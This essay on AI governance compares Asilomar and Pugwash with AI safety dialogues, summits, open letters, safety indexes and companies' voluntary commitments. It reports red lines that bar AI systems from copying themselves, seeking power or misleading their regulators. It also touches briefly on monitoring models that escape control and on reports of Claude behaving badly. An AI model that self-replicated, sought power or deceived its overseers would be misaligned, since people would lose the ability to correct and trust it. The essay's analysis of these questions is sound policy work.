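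That law came from people whom the conference had left out. Before Asilomar, the Boston branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that the public had to take part in such decisions. Nobody from the branch attended. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. The city halted all such work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended stricter rules than the NIH's.

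By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own regulations. Companies learned to value them, because a firm with a permit was less likely to face a sudden public revolt. Commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use, so the debate the conference had missed became the most important one for the industry.

Other critics object to what the conference left off its agenda. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and would have added to the discussion of that threat. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on the immediate hazards, and that society could deal with more distant problems as they approached. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible,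 but it also meant the scientists agreed only on how to prevent accidents, not deliberate misuse.

In his essay, Berg also warned against copying Asilomar. He thought it worked because the scientists raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests, before opposition had hardened. He doubted that the same approach would work for disputes involving commercial interests and conflicting values. AI developers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but they have far more money at stake than the biologists did in 1975. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to be careful, but because the feared microbes never appeared, it is not evidence that their care prevented a disaster.

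### What can Pugwash take credit for?

The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. About thirty attended the first, in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, among others. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

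We can be most confident that Pugwash carried ideas and messages between people who otherwise had few ways to talk. In 1962 Soviet and American participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Diplomats took up the idea, but their governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. In 1967 two Frenchmen, one of them a Pugwash scientist, carried messages between Henry Kissinger, acting for the US government, and the leaders of North Vietnam, but that attempt at peace talks also failed.

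It is much harder to show that any treaty depended on Pugwash. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis and years of public alarm about fallout, so both governments had other reasons to sign. The case is stronger for missile defence. Soviet leaders at first saw no harm in it. American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. But American officials made the same argument to the Soviet premier in 1967, and both countries wanted to avoid the expense.

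Pugwash also suffered from problems that Guest and colleagues want AI talks to avoid. Much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, and President Johnson's administration generally avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American participants had to theirs, which limited what the Soviets could say but may have helped ideas reach Moscow. Guest and colleagues expect a similar imbalance between Chinese and American AI experts.

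### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest AI equivalent to Pugwash began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are based in the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are based in China. According to CHAI, the participants called for compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed specified "red lines". They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

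At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants defined the red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

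A third meeting, in Venice that September, dealt with enforcement. Under its recommendations, which Gardels reproduces, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross a red line, and a model that reached an "early-warning threshold" would need a safety case. States would create an international body to coordinate their safety authorities and, in time, set standards for verification. Participants met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

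These statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on specific dangers while their governments were competing. There is less evidence that the statements changed any developer's conduct. The Venice text says it builds on companies' existing policies, so the companies had some influence on the scientists.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has a "critical" cyber rating, has arguably crossed the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks. The statement rules out the ability itself, whereas OpenAI's framework permits such a model if its safeguards are good enough. A developer could argue that defenders need the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. The scientists would reply that safeguards can fail or a thief can copy the weights. Dialogue produced a clear rule, but OpenAI, the first company to reach the line, had never agreed to it.

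Developers have probably also missed the target of spending a third of their research budgets on safety. In December 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more" resources and talent, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If developers were already meeting the target, a tenfold increase would take more than three times their whole research budget.

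### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Official summits have more power to change conduct, because governments can create institutions and pressure companies. The four held so far have attracted more countries over time but focused less on catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Main text | Who agreed to it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Government testing and an international scientific report |
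| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, then 20 | More companies published safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | No clear change in frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | No clear change in frontier safety |

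The British government used the upcoming Bletchley summit as an occasion to ask leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so in the week before it. The government also launched an AI Safety Institute, which worked with its American counterpart to test a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in October 2024. The summit was only partly responsible for that test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already promised Britain early access to their models in June 2023. The scientific report that Bengio chairs is more clearly a result of the summit, because the countries there commissioned it.

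The Seoul commitments developed from a practice that Anthropic had already adopted. In October 2023 the British government issued a guide to nine safety practices, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembled Anthropic's approach. Britain and South Korea then persuaded sixteen companies to promise something similar at Seoul. Each company would:

1. define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable;
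2. explain how it would keep the risk below that level;
3. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
4. publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in France.

The governments took an idea that METR and Anthropic had developed, set a deadline for it and brought in many more companies. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Several published their first framework shortly before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Publishing a framework does not show how well a company has kept its promises.

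Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work together on thresholds for severe risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not join them.

By the time of the Paris summit, the name had changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action". The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. A few days later Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute, and that June the US government removed "safety" from the name of its institute.

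At the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, leading developers voluntarily pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges may well be useful, especially to people whose languages developers have neglected, but they do not address the threats that had dominated Bletchley. An American official at the New Delhi summit said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

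Broadening the agenda is defensible because it gave more governments a reason to attend. A country with no frontier developer has little to contribute to a discussion of dangerous capabilities, and may care more about whether its people can use AI at all. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi text, but it committed them to little. One demanding promise from the few countries and companies able to build frontier models would do more to establish a norm of careful development than eighty signatures on a general statement.

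The next summit in the series is due in Geneva in 2027. Leaders may return to the subject of safety sooner or more forcefully at the Manchester summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain takes over the group's presidency in January 2027, and ABC News reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the summit.

### The Singapore Consensus

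While governments were losing interest in safety, researchers made progress on a smaller question: what should they study together? In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. They included staff from leading American developers and academics from China. In May they published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the work into three areas:

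- *Assessment*: measuring how dangerous a system is.
- *Development*: building systems that do what their designers intend.
- *Control*: monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when they misbehave.

The areas are meant to back one another up. If assessment misses a danger and the design does not prevent it, monitoring may still catch it.

The participants looked for research that competitors would benefit from sharing. Aircraft manufacturers compete for customers but exchange information about accidents because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI developers might similarly share methods for detecting a model that has escaped its developer's control.

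The text helped establish shared definitions, but it contains no request for companies to delay models or change how they release them. We also can't easily tell how it affected research, because many participants already worked on the topics they listed as priorities. A joint project or pooled fund that participants said they had started because of the meeting would be better evidence of an effect.

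### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, which had also helped to organize the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, then ran confidential discussions about the text and published the result on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff took part.

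Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarizes the summit's principles. AI should serve people and the environment, caution at the frontier is common sense, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Other principles concern fairness, work and education.

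The principles are too recent for any change in conduct to be traced to them yet, and tracing one later may be hard. The foundation describes the companies as contributors, not signatories, so an outsider can't tell what each of them accepted. Companies could also cite "prudence at the frontier" to justify very different decisions, such as Anthropic delaying a training run or a competitor going ahead after a week of tests. The foundation describes the principles as a set of values and limits for judging new dilemmas, not a system of regulation.

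According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. The King asked for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles. A government could help by turning one of them into a requirement with a deadline, much as Britain and South Korea did with frontier safety frameworks.

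### Is dialogue a substitute for action?

Critics suspect that companies like talks because they can look responsible without giving anything up. A chief executive who attends a reception at Buckingham Palace can then tell legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Asilomar gives this suspicion some support. Berg counted avoiding restrictive national legislation among the conference's benefits, and noted that the participants did not want others to write the rules for their research.

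But the biologists had stopped their experiments before they met, and afterwards they accepted inconvenient rules that a public agency could enforce. Talks that delay a law are harmful if they put nothing in its place. The Seoul commitments did put something in place, because companies without a framework had to write one. It is harder to say this of the Paris and New Delhi summits, though they should be compared with what governments would otherwise have done, and many had no plans to regulate frontier AI.

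Narrow guest lists are a harder problem. None of the nineteen people who signed the statement from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety represented OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Dumfries House talks included the companies but were private. Small groups of well-informed people reach agreement more easily, and Guest and colleagues advise organizers to choose participants who will engage constructively. As a result, people who bear the risk but don't share the profits may never get a chance to object.

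One possible remedy is for experts to write the first draft in a small meeting, provided that a wider group can still change it. Most members of the review board in Cambridge were not specialists, yet they produced workable rules for a technical subject, and they did not have to worry that they would lose grants or colleagues over a ban. A wider group has little chance to change a text that is already finished when it is published at a palace.

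Talks can also leak sensitive knowledge. Guest and colleagues worry that researchers who compare safety methods will reveal how to build more capable models. This could speed up the race to build advanced AI, help the more reckless developers catch up, and make companies unwilling to send their best people. They suggest that organizers ban technical specifics, keep the discussion to conceptual questions, and choose participants who will respect the ban.

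Restricting what participants share would prevent some leaks, but it would also rule out some of the most useful exchanges. At Asilomar, scientists used their free time to design weakened bacteria that would make experiments safer, and agreed to share them with any researcher who wanted them. A rival laboratory could do little to misuse these bacteria. Methods for making an AI system follow instructions more reliably are more awkward to share, because they can make a competitor's system more useful as well as safer. Developers can more readily exchange incident reports or ways to detect a stolen model, which would protect people without giving anyone much help in building a stronger model.

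## What do open letters and public warnings change?

Closed talks can change the minds of the people who attend, and campaigners, scientists and company employees have tried to reach everyone else through open letters, statements against individual companies and published grades. Developers don't have to obey these. But people follow a norm because of what they expect of one another, and a public statement can change those expectations even when nobody meets its demands.

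### How a statement can build a norm

An employee who would like her company to slow down may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues disagree. If many of them agree with her but make the same assumption, they all stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as proof of disagreement. When the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, it wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, gave a similar aim.

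A list of signatures shows the minimum number of people who agree with a letter, but not what share of the whole group agrees. When employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, 533 of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic. That is about a tenth of the 5,300 employees reported four months later in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A worried employee there could see that others shared her concern, but not what the other nine-tenths thought.

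Public statements also give a practice a name, so a journalist can ask a chief executive whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which called for a "pause". By 2026 company employees wanted the ability to "pace" development, and Amodei used the same word in his September essay.

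Once a company has endorsed a practice, backing out is more embarrassing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces OpenAI's response to the employees, in which the company accepted that the world may need to slow AI's advance "at some point in the future". If OpenAI later lobbied against every means of doing so, its critics could quote that response, although the date is vague enough for the company to argue that the time had not yet come.

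Officials also benefit, because a good statement gives them a demand short enough to quote and a list of experts to call.

### Four statements compared

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | More than 31,000 people, including Elon Musk | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading developer paused |
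| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Political leaders quoted it |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Scientists, clergy, celebrities, and politicians of left and right | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No ban |
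| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | US support for building the tools to slow AI down | OpenAI endorsed it |

The signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted every lab to stop at once, in a way the public could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how verification would work. A company willing to stop therefore could not have known whether its rivals had stopped too. Signing did not guarantee restraint either, since Musk signed the letter and had incorporated xAI that same month.

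The letter was also long enough to include many points that readers could object to. Its signers asked, for example, whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts expressed concern after the letter cited their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, thought the letter neglected harms that were already happening. Still, the letter had some political effect. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament called for a summit on powerful AI and wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message, though they found parts of it alarmist.

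The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence, puts extinction from AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could easily sign it because it did not require their companies to do anything. It was also easy for politicians to quote, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address in September 2023. Britain announced the Bletchley summit eight days after the statement appeared, but the prime minister had met the three chief executives the week before the statement came out and might well have called the summit anyway.

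The signers of the 2025 statement made a much clearer demand, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. No chief executive of a leading developer signed.

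The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll as the institute reported it does not show this, because someone who wants regulation, or has no opinion, may still want their own country to develop it first. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

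### Why ask for tools and not for a slowdown?

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Those means might include a reliable way to measure how much computing power a company uses for training, or inspectors whom both American and Chinese developers would trust.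 The pause letter had effectively asked companies to trust that others would slow down too. If companies could check on one another, they could agree to a slowdown without relying on that trust.

A narrow request also attracts more signers. An engineer who wants a slowdown today can sign alongside one who doubts that it will ever be necessary but wants the option, and neither has to call their employer's current work reckless. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

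However, the signers did not say when anyone should use the tools. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the same month, criticizes the companies' own calls for restraint on similar grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. Neither had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those details, a company could support the development of tools for years while continuing to race.

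The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the events around it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The White House accord in September did not give the employees what they had asked for, though its independent auditors could one day help verify a slowdown.

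### A statement against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They also say Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

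The centre said in its announcement that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A coalition this broad is hard to dismiss as one faction with a grudge. But its members would not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so they can damage Anthropic's reputation more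 easily than they can establish a rule for it to follow. Some also have ties to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised it on safety.

Anthropic replied to its safety critics in general terms. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. NPR reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would spend "as long as is necessary" on training and releasing its models to be confident that they were safe. These answers restate the company's aims without addressing whether it weakened its pledges or why.

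Anthropic had given a more specific account of its lobbying in October, after someone leaked its draft of a federal AI bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it a very bad sign that the company would offer such a weak text as a starting point. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he added that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

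The signers single out Anthropic, while acknowledging that its rivals are racing too, because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". If critics punish companies more for breaking promises than for making none, other developers will learn to promise less. But Amodei's race to the top works only if recruits and customers can tell a careful company from one that merely claims to be careful, so someone has to check those claims.

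Investors do not seem to have been deterred, since Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. The company announced its six-week training delay twelve days after the statement, but Amodei had been calling for pacing since September, so the timing is weak evidence that the statement caused the delay.

### Grading every company

Published ratings judge all developers on the same scale, so they avoid singling one out. For the fourth edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

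| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Previous grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

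The large gaps in this table mean more than the small ones. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, a difference that one slightly more generous grader could have erased. But no plausible change in the graders' generosity would bring Mistral or DeepSeek level with Anthropic. No company scored above D+ in the area the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

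The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the index. More careful companies may have less to hide, but the index may also reward companies for talking to the people who grade them. Its indicators include whether a company took part in the survey and whether it endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A developer could reasonably oppose a ban and still test its models thoroughly. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open-weight developers, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need.

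David Krueger, one of the seven graders, and Max Tegmark both signed the November statement against Anthropic. This does not necessarily contradict the grades, because the graders use absolute standards, and a company can score higher than its weak competitors without being safe.

The index has at least led to more disclosure. In December 2025 the institute announced that five leading companies had completed its survey for the first time. It is less clear that its grades change how companies develop AI. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching.

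### What do the warnings do to their audience?

Many critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for example, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes and paid too little attention to the everyday errors of current chatbots.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three online experiments in which they showed a total of 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

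The experiments' large samples make them good evidence that people can worry about both extinction and harms such as fraud and bias. But legislatures have limited time. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and spends three on extinction, it has only seven left for other subjects, however much its members care about them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

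There is less evidence about officials. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information attracted more engagement than a plain message, and did so about equally. This suggests that campaigners don't need a technical report to get a legislator's attention. However, a legislator who opens a link may still not vote for a bill.

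### Talking a race into existence

Warnings about an AI race can help start one if enough people come to believe them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of racing is dangerous whether or not anyone is racing, because it encourages people to see other developers as enemies, makes it harder to discuss openly how AI should develop, and makes precautions seem optional.

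For example, in the first of the two games described earlier, companies A and B are each 70% confident that the other will be careful. That is just above the two-thirds they need, so both are careful. A newspaper then wrongly reports that B is racing to win. A's confidence falls to 60%, so A starts to rush. B notices and rushes too, which makes the report true.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually ahead, but the warnings added to the pressure for a large American build-up.

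In a 2018 survey experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some of 2,000 American adults a short text about competition with China. A nationalist text did little to change their views, but one about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI. Warnings about a race can therefore calm the public, at least briefly. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were more concerned about governments and researchers, who can act on their fears.

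Campaigners can't easily avoid talking about competition, because it is their main reason for wanting coordination. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He meant it as an argument for slowing down together, but a reader who thinks cooperation is hopeless could take it as a reason to hurry. Campaigners can reduce this danger by also reporting competitors' precautions, so that readers don't overestimate how reckless everyone else is.

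### Advertising, fatigue and backlash

A developer's warning about its own product can also help to sell it. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses Anthropic of turning Claude's bad behaviour into hype. The company's announcement that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human described both a danger and a valuable product.

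A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so it is better to look at whether the company does anything costly as a result, such as withholding the model from customers who would pay for it. The warnings of catastrophe in Anthropic's share prospectus are weak evidence of whether the company is sincere, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and disclosure also helps protect companies from lawsuits.

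Repeated warnings may lose their effect if nothing seems to happen. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. People can tell within hours that a tornado warning was false, whereas most warnings about AI have no date. Vague warnings are harder to disprove, but people may still tire of them, and companies can't tell from them when to act. Campaigners could link a warning to a specific event, such as a model becoming able to do most of a developer's research.

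Warnings can also become associated with one political party, as happened with climate change. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found that Republican voters' scepticism grew more in response to messages from Democratic politicians in the news than to messages from their own side. If AI follows the same pattern, Bannon's signature may have won the superintelligence statement more support among Republicans than another Nobel laureate's would have.

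## Do companies keep commitments that nobody enforces?

Critics can shame a company for breaking a promise only if they can tell it did. Since 2023 AI developers have made enough public promises for researchers to check some, and other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. Both track records help in judging whether the six signatories of the White House accord will keep their promises.

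### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included attacking their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

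The commitments were too vague to check directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed it had met the indicator.

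OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Apple, the last to sign, met four, or 13.3%. The average was 53%, but companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
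| Rewarding outsiders who report problems | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Wang and colleagues also give a lower average for weight security, 17%. The two averages differ because the paper lists Palantir, a data analysis company, with a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. Weight security ranks last with either average.

### What public evidence can miss

A company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company that described its defences in detail might help a thief get past them. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. The low score for third-party reporting, on which eight of the sixteen companies scored zero, is stronger evidence that companies didn't keep that commitment. A reward for finding flaws works only if researchers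 know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it.

Scores can also be too generous. Half the companies had no models that produced images or sound, yet most of them got full marks for labelling such material. The other half averaged 84%, so labelling would still rank first without them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because every indicator counts equally, a company could fail all three indicators for securing model weights and still score 90%.

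We can't tell from the study how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored 74% on average, while the other companies scored 41%. The association may have helped its members comply, but its members are also large developers that already had safety teams. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

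### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul signatories, sixteen at first and later twenty, had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty that had done so by March 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. xAI's framework was only a draft. Of the other eight companies, IBM had summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a policy for AI on its devices, and six had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

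METR counted the same twelve in December. The missing eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had promised nothing at Seoul, had none either. The summit probably prompted several companies to publish in time, but afterward those that had missed the deadline had little reason to catch up.

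The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original signatories had fallen short of the promise in some respect, including Meta, even though it had published its framework on time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve documents in much more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified. None defined an acceptable level of risk in terms that an outsider could verify.

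A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects companies promising less than they could have, though low marks are not surprising when a field as young as AI safety is held to the standards of aviation.

These grades assess companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents promise. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference, yet Anthropic later let METR publish a review that partly disagreed with the company.

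### Models without a timely safety report

Companies had also promised public reports on their new models. In 2025 several came late, and one never came:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
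| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release, much as OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Despite the label, people already using Gemini 2.5 Pro faced the same risks as they would have after an official launch. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

A three-week delay matters because the report is most useful before people start to rely on a model. In 2026 the argument shifted from whether companies publish reports to what the reports contain. The Midas Project, for example, complained that OpenAI's reports lacked the risk tiers the company had promised.

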